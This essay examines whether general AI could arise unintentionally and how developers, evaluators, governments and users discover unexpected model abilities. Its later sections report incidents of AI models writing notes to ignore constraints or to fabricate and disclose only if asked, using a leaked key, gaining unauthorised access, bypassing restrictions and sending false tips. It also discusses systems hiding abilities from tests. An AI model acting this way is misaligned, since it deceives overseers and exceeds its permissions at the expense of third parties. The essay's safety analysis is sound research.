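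In *AI origin question* (2015), hairyfigment, a user of the forum LessWrong, asked how AGI might plausibly come about and offered eight starting points: an improved version of Siri, a program that writes Google ads people will click on, one that does the same for spam, a trading program, a maker of viral music videos, an artificial programmer, a program that searches data for threats to national security, and uploads (human brains copied into software). A company or government agency might order any of these except the uploads without any interest in general intelligence.

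### Do markets reward breadth?

Another user, Viliam, thought that the trading program had the greatest incentive to be general. It has to work out whether a nanotechnology company's projects are realistic, and do the same for companies in every other industry, while a program that writes ads about nanotechnology only has to make them interesting. Viliam added that having this incentive doesn't mean the problem has been solved.

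A company can also save money by replacing many narrow systems with a broad one. Translating directly between every pair of 100 languages, in both directions, would take 9,900 separate models, all of which could be replaced by one multilingual network of the kind Google built in 2016. Language models can replace a much wider range of systems. A laboratory pays for pretraining once and sells the result to retailers, programmers and hospitals, so a broad model can be profitable even if each customer wants only one service.

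The main objection is that a company can offer many services without building one system that does everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and argues that a large collection of specialised services could have it. If a client wanted a new design tool, one service might clarify the request, others design and build the tool, and others test it. Developers can test and replace these services separately, and use some to check others. Drexler therefore finds the practical incentives for building a single, self-modifying AGI agent surprisingly weak.

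Drexler expected services such as translation and aircraft design to come from largely separate systems, but the same language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. His argument was mainly against agents that rewrite themselves, though, and a company can sell a broad model whose parameters stay fixed. He was right that companies would shape general technology into specific services, as they now do with prompts, fine-tuning and tools. Markets seem to reward breadth, but not necessarily agents that rewrite themselves.

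### Can a system become general without being designed to?

Training has produced many individual abilities that nobody aimed for, such as translation in PaLM. General competence would require a great many such abilities in one system.

Drexler's main example, translation, shows how a narrow product could lead to general intelligence. The task is limited, but a translator could benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering. A company that cared only about translation might therefore keep rewarding its model for learning more about every subject.

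Drexler draws a more reassuring conclusion. He argues that if a developer optimises a translation system for both quality and efficiency, training will concentrate its computation on using its knowledge to translate. A system could then know a lot of chemistry without being any good at planning experiments. He also distinguishes the capacity to learn from competence. Even a perfectly general learning method would not give a system every skill, because time, data and computing power are limited.

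How much a product can learn beyond its intended task depends heavily on the system. Each of the pricing algorithms described earlier stored everything it learned in a table of 3,375 numbers, so it could not have learned chemistry however long it competed. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had far more capacity, but their skills barely helped with other tasks. Language models have much broader abilities, largely because they learn from human writing, which covers nearly everything.

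This makes some of the 2015 starting points look unlikely. A model that ranks ads learns from records of who clicked on what, and those records contain few mathematical proofs. If the company started from a pretrained language model instead, it might get a system that can do mathematics, but most of the generality would have come from the laboratory that trained that model, probably on purpose.

### A gradual path

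Tomasik, in *Artificial general intelligence as a continuation of existing software and societal trends*, suspects that there will be no single moment when a narrow program becomes general, though the accident argument often brings one to mind. He agrees that general intelligence differs in kind from what a rabbit or a laptop has, since neither could learn calculus by watching lectures, but he expects AI to reach it in many small steps. DeepMind's 2015 system for playing Atari games was more general than programs written for one game, and OpenAI's GPT-2 could translate, summarise and answer questions in a rudimentary way.

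His reason is that intelligence, like an economy, seems to depend on many parts. Suppose that an economy has 100 equal sectors, and that one grows by 10,000% in a year while the others grow by 2%. The whole economy grows by a factor of

$$0.01 \times 101 + 0.99 \times 1.02 \approx 2$$

Doubling in a year would be extraordinary, but it is much less than the 101-fold growth of the one sector.

The example works because the sectors add up, but abilities may combine differently. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a system gets nine of them right 99% of the time and the tenth only 1% of the time. It completes the task about 1% of the time. If the weak step improves to 99%, the success rate rises to about 90%. A system that lacks one important skill, such as keeping track of a long plan, could therefore become much more general when it acquires that skill. Tomasik says that neither side of this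 debate has a conclusive argument, which seems fair.

### Would the team notice?

If progress is gradual, a team has many chances to notice it. Tomasik expects advances in narrow AI to attract so much attention from governments, academics and journalists that a small group would struggle to have an outsized influence. But gradual change also gives the team no obvious point at which to stop and call its system general. People disagree about how far along even the most closely watched developers are. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* argues that AI firms are not very close to a system that could threaten people, though it describes an industry consensus that transformative systems are only years away.

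An unintended capability would be harder to notice if it resembled what the product was supposed to do. hairyfigment pointed out that several of the listed programs, including the ad writer and the trading program, would have to manipulate people to some degree. If one of them got better at this, no one would be suspicious, because it would seem to be doing its job well. In later experiments with simulated users, language models learned to manipulate the susceptible ones, which makes this worry more credible.

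How quickly people discover an ability also depends on what they can ask of a system. Users discovered GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's chess ability within a day because they could type anything. An ad-ranking model outputs only a probability between 0 and 1, so nobody can ask it to play chess, and its makers could overlook a broad ability for years. But the narrow output also makes a broad ability less likely, since training rewards the model only for what improves its predictions of clicks.

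*Foom & Doom 1* argues that a new kind of AI, needing far less training compute than language models, could go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research and development. The essay describes this as an unusual belief. If it is right, outsiders might have almost no warning. But the essay's main concern is researchers who are deliberately trying to replace language models with something more powerful, so it gives more support to the idea that general intelligence could arrive unexpectedly than to the idea that it could be built by accident.

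### Powerful without being general

A team that asks only whether its system is AGI could miss a more important problem. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system *prepotent* if its deployment would meet two conditions:

- It would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry.
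- No group of people could stop or reverse the transformation, even if they all agreed to try.

A prepotent AI system would not have to be generally intelligent. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus that kills a much larger organism. The virus doesn't need to be more intelligent than its host, only to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI system might become prepotent by copying itself and using up resources too quickly for people to respond, or by persuading nations to hand over control.

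Critch and Krueger use the term *unrecognized prepotence* for cases in which developers don't realise in time that a system is or will become prepotent. This can happen in two ways. A system may be harmless at release and become prepotent later, while its developers lack information about what it is doing, ignore that information or misunderstand it. Or it may already be prepotent at release, because nobody assessed it or the assessment was wrong. A perfect test of the system's current abilities before release could have caught the problem only in the second case.

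Either way, the developers would have planned their precautions for a weaker system. Critch and Krueger also warn that a selection process could favour systems that hide their abilities. If a company discards every version that shows a dangerous skill in testing, it may keep one that has the skill but doesn't show it. Charles Ofria saw something similar when his digital organisms evolved to stop copying themselves whenever he tested them.

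In another of their scenarios, the dangerous system results from the combined work of two groups. One group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning development but lacks one key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm, which the first group's system finds and uses to gain that ability. Each group might have assessed its own work correctly. The same risk exists in Drexler's world of services, where only the collection of services has general ability and nobody may be responsible for testing the whole.

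Critch and Krueger offer these as scenarios to prevent, not as forecasts, and write that the AI systems of 2020 posed no existential risk. They give reasons developers might make this mistake but can't say how often it would happen.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a broader category that doesn't require such extreme power. The paper sorts society-wide harms from AI by who created the technology and what they expected. A harm is "bigger than expected" if one identifiable group created the AI and did not expect it to have a major effect on society.

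In one fictional story, a company tests a chatbot that gives advice about stress. Users like it during a six-month trial, so the company releases a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties become regular users. The bot often advises them to distance themselves from whatever is causing their stress. The trial had not included whole groups of friends, but after the release, friends get the same advice and take it more seriously. Many of them leave their jobs or drop out of college together, and unemployment rises.

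The bot is no more capable at the end of the story than in the trial. Its makers misjudged the effect of many copies giving the same advice. Critch and Russell therefore suggest that AI systems should behave more cautiously as the number of copies in use grows, which requires each copy to have some estimate of how many others there are. The story makes it easier to believe that a company could badly underestimate its own product, but it is not evidence that a product could become generally intelligent unnoticed.

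### Who would get there first?

Manfred made the best-known objection to accidental AGI in a 2015 reply to hairyfigment. He said that if people know enough to make commercial machine learning products generally intelligent by mistake, they know enough to make AGI intentionally. He thought AGI would most plausibly come from somebody trying to create it.

hairyfigment answered with a question about where that knowledge would come from. Had nobody used it to make "tons of money" before people knew that it was enough for AGI? On this view, companies would sell every partial advance along the way, and one of their products might turn out to be general before anyone had set out to build a general system.

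Manfred's objection is less decisive for machine learning than for bridge building, because engineers can know how to train a model without knowing what it will be able to do. A team could therefore have a method sufficient to build AGI and not realise it. But people who want AGI can use the same method, and they have more reason to push it as far as it will go.

A simple model shows what the two of them disagreed about. Suppose that all the undeclared projects together would produce general systems at an average rate of $a$ per year, and all the declared ones at a rate of $d$. If the rates are constant and the projects are independent, then

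$$P(\text{the first is undeclared}) = \frac{a}{a+d}$$

With 200 companies at a rate of 0.001 each and three laboratories at 0.2 each, $a$ is 0.2 and $d$ is 0.6, so the chance is 25%. These numbers are made up, but many unlikely accidents can add up to a serious possibility. The chance also depends heavily on the declared projects. If there were none, the first general system would be certain to come from an undeclared one.

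hairyfigment assumed something close to that. The people then trying to make AGI "seem like kooks", hairyfigment wrote, without much support from respectable people. This was already doubtful, because Google had bought DeepMind, which had AGI as its goal, the year before. OpenAI's founders announced their organisation about six weeks after the exchange. Manfred did better on intentions but not on institutions, since he expected academia or a government arms race to finish the job.

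Drexler saw very little practical need for AGI agents, but he still thought that people would probably build them unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to realise the dream of AGI.

### The Transformer

The most important real case began as work on machine translation. In 2017, eight researchers at Google developed the *Transformer*, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. According to The Japan Times (2023), the idea came up over lunch, when they were discussing how to make computers generate text more efficiently. They experimented for five months and published their results without realising how important their discovery was.

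The leading translation networks of the time read a sentence one word at a time. Uszkoreit (2017), a co-inventor of the Transformer, illustrates the drawback in his post *Transformer* with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". Such a network can't determine what "bank" means until it reaches the last word. A Transformer compares "bank" with every other word in a single step.

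To do this, it computes three vectors for each word, called a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. As Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) explain in *Attention Is All You Need*, the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$ depends on how well $i$'s query matches $j$'s key:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}}}$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The network then updates word $i$ using the weighted average of all the values. Suppose the exponent for "bank" is 3 with "river", 1 with "crossing" and 0 with each of the other seven words, including "bank" itself. The weight on "river" is $e^3/(e^3 + e + 7)$, or about 0.67, so "river" supplies about two-thirds of the average that updates "bank".

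The formula works on any sequence that a network can turn into vectors, so it isn't limited to translation, or even to language. The comparisons for different words also don't depend on one another, so chips can do them at the same time, which makes training faster.

Vaswani and colleagues aimed mainly to improve translation while using less computation. They trained on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences and, separately, on 36 million English and French pairs. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, more than two points above the previous best.

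However, they thought the design could be useful beyond translation. They also tried it on parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, and with little adaptation it beat all but one of the earlier methods. By August 2017, Uszkoreit wrote, the team was already applying it to images and video. Computer Vision News' *Understanding Google's Transformer* reports that another Google paper, "One Model to Learn Them All", came out in the same week as the Transformer paper. So they intended some breadth, but how far it would go was a surprise. Others underestimated the work too, and one survey of AGI projects left out Google Brain, where several of the eight worked.

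### From a translator to general models

The Transformer is good evidence that people working on a commercial project can produce an essential part of a general system without recognising its importance. But it was only a network design, and the models in the 2017 paper could do little except translate or parse. Other people had to decide to train much larger versions on much broader data.

OpenAI, which had already said it wanted to build AGI, did this with its GPT models (the T stands for Transformer) from 2018 onwards. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that their larger English–German model took $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations to train. Google's PaLM, five years later, took roughly 110,000 times as many. A company is unlikely to pay for that much computation without someone asking what the model is for.

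Manfred's objection therefore fits this history better than hairyfigment's reply. The Google team published its design, so anyone who wanted AGI could use it. In the formula, the accidental discovery mostly increased $d$, the rate for declared projects. hairyfigment was partly right, because companies did sell translation, chatbots and coding assistants on the way to more general systems. Two items on the 2015 list, the improved assistant and the artificial programmer, became major products, but the laboratories that sell the leading versions also say they want AGI.

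The premise about markets has held up well, since companies have made a lot of money from models that handle many kinds of tasks. That success also gave them a reason to pursue generality openly. The premise that general competence needs no design has only partly held up. Developers chose broad data and large models because they wanted broad ability, though they did not target each ability their models gained. No model is known to have become generally competent from the data of one narrow product.

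The claim that a team might not recognise what it has built is right about the Transformer. It looks much weaker for a complete general system, because the developers of today's broadest models aimed for generality and advertised it. The conclusion that general intelligence could be built by accident is weaker still, because the strongest systems came from projects that openly pursued it.

This is only one history, and it can't rule out an unrecognised general system, because nobody would have reported one. But with current methods, such a system would need so much computing power that the project would at least show up in the company's accounts. With a much cheaper method, like the one *Foom & Doom 1* predicts, a product team could train a general system on an ordinary budget, though the laboratories that want AGI could use the method too.

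## How unintended abilities are found, and by whom

Testing finds only the abilities that somebody thought to look for or happened to try. Ganguli and colleagues describe this as a general problem with language models, because people can type anything into them. Whole areas of competence may stay unknown until someone types an input that reveals them, and larger models are harder to characterise than small ones.

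One example is AI Dungeon, a text game built on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. A player types an action, such as opening a tavern door, and the model writes what happens next. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any subject, which gave them back-door access to everything GPT-3 could do. A tester who only played the game as intended would have missed most of those abilities.

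Test results are therefore lopsided. Repeated success shows that a model has an ability, but failure shows only that these inputs did not bring it out. Even on a single fixed task, $n$ failures in a row are compatible with a success rate $p$ of up to about $3/n$, because at that rate the chance of seeing no successes is still

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} = e^{-3} \approx 0.05$$

A model that fails all 100 attempts at a task could still have a 3% chance of succeeding on each attempt. If customers then made a million similar attempts, 30,000 of them might work.

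### Tests written in advance

The most systematic method is a fixed set of tests for dangerous capabilities. A developer lists the abilities it worries about, writes tasks and scoring rules for each, and gives every new model the same tasks. For example, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes tests for specific risks such as reward hacking, for requests that break its usage policy, and for coding and computer use. Because the tasks stay the same, the results show whether a new model has improved. AISI could tell that Mythos Preview was better at attacking networks than Opus 4.6 because both had attacked the same simulated network.

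Fixed tests miss any ability they don't cover, and they become uninformative once models score near the maximum. Most are also short, and *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that short benchmarks may miss behaviour that appears only when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or tools.

Developers can run the same tests on snapshots saved during training to see roughly when an ability appeared. This helps explain where the ability came from and can give the company weeks of warning before release. But in the small Pythia models described earlier, some abilities rose sharply between one snapshot and the next, so widely spaced tests might give no warning at all. Early snapshots are also base models, so a test written for a finished assistant will understate their abilities unless the developer adds worked examples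 or a little fine-tuning.

In *red-teaming*, experts probe a model freely and use its replies to decide what to try next. Willison (2025) describes a good amateur example in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Sam Patterson, a strong player of GeoGuessr, an online game about guessing where a picture was taken, played five rounds against o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had just released. Patterson guessed better in three rounds, but o3 won narrowly on points because its two best guesses were so close to the true locations. He then put false GPS coordinates into the image files to test whether o3 would just read the location from them. o3 flagged the mismatch between coordinates in suburban Bangkok and a scene from the coffee-growing Andes.

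A fixed test would have included that trick only if its designers had thought of it. But five rounds are a small sample, and what red-teamers find depends on who they are and how much time they have. A geography expert might never try chemistry. Red-teamers' impressions are also easy to overrule. For example, OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts.

### Bringing out what a model can do

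All these methods depend on *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools or further training that testers use to bring out an ability. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed how much weak elicitation can hide. The team, from the University of Tokyo and Google, tested text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that was already on sale. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, and then gave the reasoning back to it with a request for the final answer. These are some of the results:

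| Task | Question alone | With the added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems with several steps (MultiArith) | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Joining the last letters of four words | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Simpler arithmetic problems (SingleEq) | 74.6% | 78.0% |
| Common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The model's parameters were the same in both columns. A company that had tested it only with plain questions would have underestimated its arithmetic about fourfold, and outsiders showed this by adding one sentence to the prompt. The model scored higher still, 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, when the prompt included eight worked examples with their reasoning.

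In another task, Kojima and colleagues tested whether a model could tell if a coin was still heads up after several people had each either flipped it or left it alone. Without the added sentence, the model scored 12.8%, far worse than guessing. When they changed only the words that introduced the final answer, it scored 53.8%. The first score underestimated the model, apparently in large part because of how it gave its answers rather than how it reasoned about coins.

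A more elaborate prompt does not always reveal more ability, though. The journalist Kelsey Piper found that o3 was surprisingly good at working out where photographs were taken. She had built up a very long prompt by asking the model, after each mistake, what would have helped, and many people credited the prompt for the results. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke tested o3 on 200 photographs with Piper's prompt and with a plain one. The median error was 102 km with the long prompt and 83 km with the plain one, and o3 guessed within 25 km on 59 and 58 photographs respectively.

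The experiment took about six hours and cost $15. Goedecke argues that when a model is already good at something, people who give it an elaborate prompt will credit the prompt. He is also sceptical about asking models what would have helped, because they readily generate made-up accounts of their own reasoning. To find out whether a prompt helps, testers have to score the same tasks with and without it, as Kojima and colleagues did.

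### Letting one model test another

Since people can think of only so many tests, one could ask a model to invent them. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use one model as a "scientist" to examine another, the "subject". It works as a loop:

1. The scientist sees a random sample of the tasks found so far.
2. It writes a new kind of task as a short Python program, with instructions, several specific examples and a scoring rule. If a task has no single right answer, GPT-4o acts as the judge.
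3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and throws it away unless it is interestingly new.
4. The subject tries the task several times. Consistent success goes down as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o played both roles. Over 5,000 rounds it produced 1,330 new tasks, in areas from Sudoku to legal texts, at about ten cents each. Surprisingly, it solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. About a fifth of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not covered everything GPT-4o could do.

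The choice of scientist model mattered a lot. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet set the tasks for GPT-4o, it came up with 2,873 new ones, some on stranger topics such as languages for species that communicate by echo. GPT-4o was the model being tested in both cases, so the difference came from the scientist model's ideas, or perhaps from a looser standard for what counts as new. This kind of search is still limited by what the scientist model can think of. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models, which seems sensible.

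The automatic scoring of answers is harder to trust than the invention of tasks. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their verdicts on the answers mostly agreed with the automatic ones (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect). But the automatic scoring was slightly too generous and agreed less with the reviewers on very difficult tasks, where a worrying new ability might well appear. One of the paper's examples of a surprising success also looks doubtful. GPT-4o had to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. The measurements fit a pyramid three units high on a box two units high, but GPT-4o described a pyramid lying flat on its base and gave its height as both three and five.

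Lu and colleagues tested only single text exchanges, and told the scientist not to use the internet or the file system. Their system would therefore not have found a skill like Mythos Preview's, which requires many steps and access to a computer. They see it as a supplement to existing safety tests.

### Searching the records

Developers can also look for unexpected behavior in the records of how people use a model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models at OpenAI read real conversations, look for signs in users' responses that something went wrong, and try to diagnose it. This can find failures that no one had listed. It is less suited to finding unintended capabilities, because a user who gets a customer-service bot to write working Python will probably be pleased and give no sign that anything went wrong.

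Searches of this kind can miss serious cases even when the developer knows roughly what it is looking for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns security tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation. A configuration error had connected it to the real internet, and it gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic first had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth, from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August.

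Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about unauthorised access over the internet, but the first scan would have discarded a transcript in which Claude showed an unexpected skill without going online.

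### The people who train the model

Training staff are the first to see a new model. They have the data, rewards, snapshots and transcripts of its attempts, so they are best placed to tell whether an ability was untargeted. But a large training run produces far more text than they can read, and an unexpected method may show up only as a welcome rise in the score, as the accidental radio did.

Pearl (2026), in *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'*, summarises six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September, several of them from training. During long tasks, models write summaries so that they can pick up the work later. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased model had written instructions to itself to ignore constraints. In another case, GPT-5.6 Sol lacked some historical information and wrote in its summary that it should make the information up and disclose this only if asked.

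These cases are evidence about propensities, since writing a misleading note takes no new skill. A third case involved both a propensity and some skill. A research model could not register on a county website to get income data, so it searched for a leaked access key, found one and tried to use it. When the key did not work, the model made up plausible figures.

Staff who notice an unintended ability may also have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure can embarrass the company, delay a launch or help competitors. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. The day before, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had reported finding about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers,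 which had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. The pages had been deleted, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, without access to OpenAI's records.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* reports that OpenAI then wrote that it was "past time" for standards on sharing such incidents. The company published the six cases with a new framework for reporting misbehaviour, under which it aims to publish soon after it observes a problem, even if it hasn't explained or fixed it. This is an improvement, because a company that waits for a full explanation may never publish. But OpenAI still decides what counts as misbehaviour worth reporting, and a surprising skill that a model uses only when asked might not qualify.

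### Internal users

Employees who use a model for their own work give it longer and messier tasks than testers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work on hard problems for very long periods. In limited internal use, it behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. It often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models usually stopped, and in one case it got past a restriction on outside access after about an hour.

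OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions, because each step could look harmless on its own. The company concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model might do. The model's unwanted persistence also revealed an ability that would have stayed hidden if it had given up sooner.

Employees can report only what they see, and an automated run may go unwatched. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages for Anthropic. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until the company told them. They found the message in the site's records, marked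 as spam, and confirmed it had never been forwarded to them. Anthropic notified them on 7 October, more than two months after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

The ability to fill in a web form was intended and not new, and the company had the records of the run all along. Any developer that runs models around the clock may have evidence of a new ability on its own servers for months before anyone reads it.

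### Outside evaluators

Evaluators such as AISI and METR bring different expertise from a model's developer and have less to lose from bad news, but they usually get less time with the model and may not get the final version. AISI, for instance, tested two versions of Mythos Preview and got clearly better results from the second. Evaluators also depend on companies for access, which gives them a reason to be tactful, and they may have agreed not to publish some of what they learn. Even so, AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 in its own security tests.

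Even preparing for an outside review can help developers find unintended abilities. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing the January incident while assembling files to share with METR.

In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

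If a model is judged safe mainly because it can't do much harm, an ability that the tests missed weakens the argument for its safety, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

### Governments

Governments can test models themselves, as Britain does through AISI, but they often learn about an ability from a company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the October report that covered cases like the police form, says the company briefed the White House on the cases involving government websites and notified each agency concerned.

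The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are the most serious known case of this kind. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The government referred to the discoveries in an announcement on 2 December, in which the National Security Agency urged a faster move to newer standards. Three days later, the companies confirmed that their models were involved. Neither company is publishing its methods or the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders can't check how promptly they reported the weaknesses.

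Officials were well placed to act on the news. Both companies now plan to move their systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026).

A government has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret, though. The NSA protects American communications and also breaks other countries' codes, so it could use an unpublished weakness. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the agency asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. That may be sensible while people replace vulnerable systems, but it would also leave fewer people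 able to judge how skilled the models are at cryptography.

Partial disclosure also causes problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements to calm people.

### Customers

Customers see a model late, but there are millions of them and they try things that no tester would. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and by the next day users were discovering that it could tell where a photograph was taken (BGR, 2025). It could zoom in on a picture, crop it and rotate it to look for clues such as street markings and shop signs. People tried it on restaurant menus and selfies, and TechSpot warned that someone could use it to find out where a stranger had been.

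o3's skill at guessing where a photo was taken has become a popular example of an ability that nobody had noticed. Goedecke writes that two weeks passed before Piper's post drew attention to it, but the date of BGR's article shows that users noticed it sooner. OpenAI may not have been surprised. Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos* traces the craze to an example in OpenAI's launch announcement, and mentions a TechCrunch test in which o3 was not much better than the older GPT-4o. Users probably discovered how well the skill worked on ordinary snapshots and how easily people could misuse it, rather than the skill itself. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI had trained for it.

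Customers can rarely settle such questions, because they don't see the training data and usually share their most impressive results. What they learn can also go out of date, because newer models can be worse at some tasks than older ones. On Goedecke's 200 photographs, the median error with a plain prompt was 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5, nearly twice that of the older o3.

Some customers also gain by keeping quiet about the abilities they find. A trader who found that a chatbot could predict a company's earnings would have a strong reason not to tell anyone, including the developer.

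### Attackers

Attackers can use everything customers can, and sometimes more. If a model's parameters are public, they can fine-tune away its refusals and run it on their own computers, where the developer keeps no records. They are also persistent. A 1% success rate, which looks like failure in a short test, is enough for someone who can automate a thousand attempts and check which ones worked.

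Attackers have the strongest reasons to keep quiet about the abilities they find, since a working method loses its value once defenders learn of it. Defenders may learn of an ability only from the damage, and even then they may not know that a model was involved. But attackers are limited observers too, because they look mainly for profitable abilities and few of them can afford the broad testing that a large company can.

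### How many people should look

Giving more people access makes it likelier that someone will find a dangerous ability, and also likelier that someone will misuse it. Suppose that each observer has a 20% chance of finding the ability and a 1% chance of leaking or misusing it, and that all the chances are independent:

| Observers | Chance that someone finds it | Chance that someone leaks or misuses it |
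|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

These numbers are invented, but they support using a moderate number of trusted observers before release, because most of the benefit comes from the first ten while the next ninety add most of the danger. The example treats the observers as independent, which is generous. People who run the same tests will miss the same things, so ten observers with different methods are more useful than a hundred with similar ones.

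The case for restricting access is strongest for abilities that can do damage before anyone can prepare. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview for this reason. The findings can also be dangerous. In its October report, Anthropic omitted the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Keeping a discovery secret protects people only until someone else makes it. Anthropic and OpenAI found cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third laboratory could too. In their statement, they point out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

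Outsiders have also found unintended abilities without access to a secret model. Kojima and colleagues raised a commercial model's scores by adding a sentence to the prompt, and the Nightingale Collective published findings that OpenAI had not.

Companies can also show outsiders their evidence without making it public. Anthropic withheld some examples from its published risk report but showed them to METR. The examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and METR could say so publicly without publishing them.

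## Which developers must look for such abilities and report them

Anthropic voluntarily showed METR some of its unpublished evidence. A law could require such disclosure, but lawmakers would first have to decide which developers it covers. Many firms train models, and it would be wasteful to make a firm test a delivery-time predictor for skill at chemistry, for example. Lawmakers can select developers by what they say they are building, how much computation they use, or what their models can do, but each method would miss some unintended abilities.

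### Declared purpose

One could list the projects whose stated goal is to build AGI. Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) did this for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They searched the web, academic papers and databases of companies and code, and asked readers of an earlier survey for suggestions. They found 72 active projects in 37 countries, about half of them in private companies. The four largest were OpenAI, DeepMind and two brain-research projects in Lausanne.

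The survey left out groups that worked only on deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) unless they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. It lists Google Brain, where several of the Transformer's inventors had worked, only in an appendix, as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI". The same appendix lists Amazon and Apple because the researchers found no sign of AGI projects there, though they noted Apple's reputation for secrecy.

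These were reasonable choices for a survey of dedicated AGI research. So many groups worked on deep learning that examining each would have been impractical, and they would have dominated the results. Fitzgerald and her co-authors acknowledged that some people expected deep learning to lead to AGI, and called their count a lower bound. They did not propose the list as a guide to which developers to watch for accidents. It would work badly for that purpose because a developer's stated aims are weak evidence about abilities it didn't aim for.

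Even declared AGI projects are hard to find. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* counted 45 in 2017. The 2020 survey found that 70 had been active in 2017, so the first search missed at least 25, some of which may not have been publicly visible then. Stated goals can also be incomplete. For example, most of the corporate projects did not mention profit. If legal duties applied only to developers who said they were building "AGI", a company could avoid them by calling its model an assistant.

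### Training compute

Under the EU's AI Act, developers have extra obligations if their general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but must provide the evidence.

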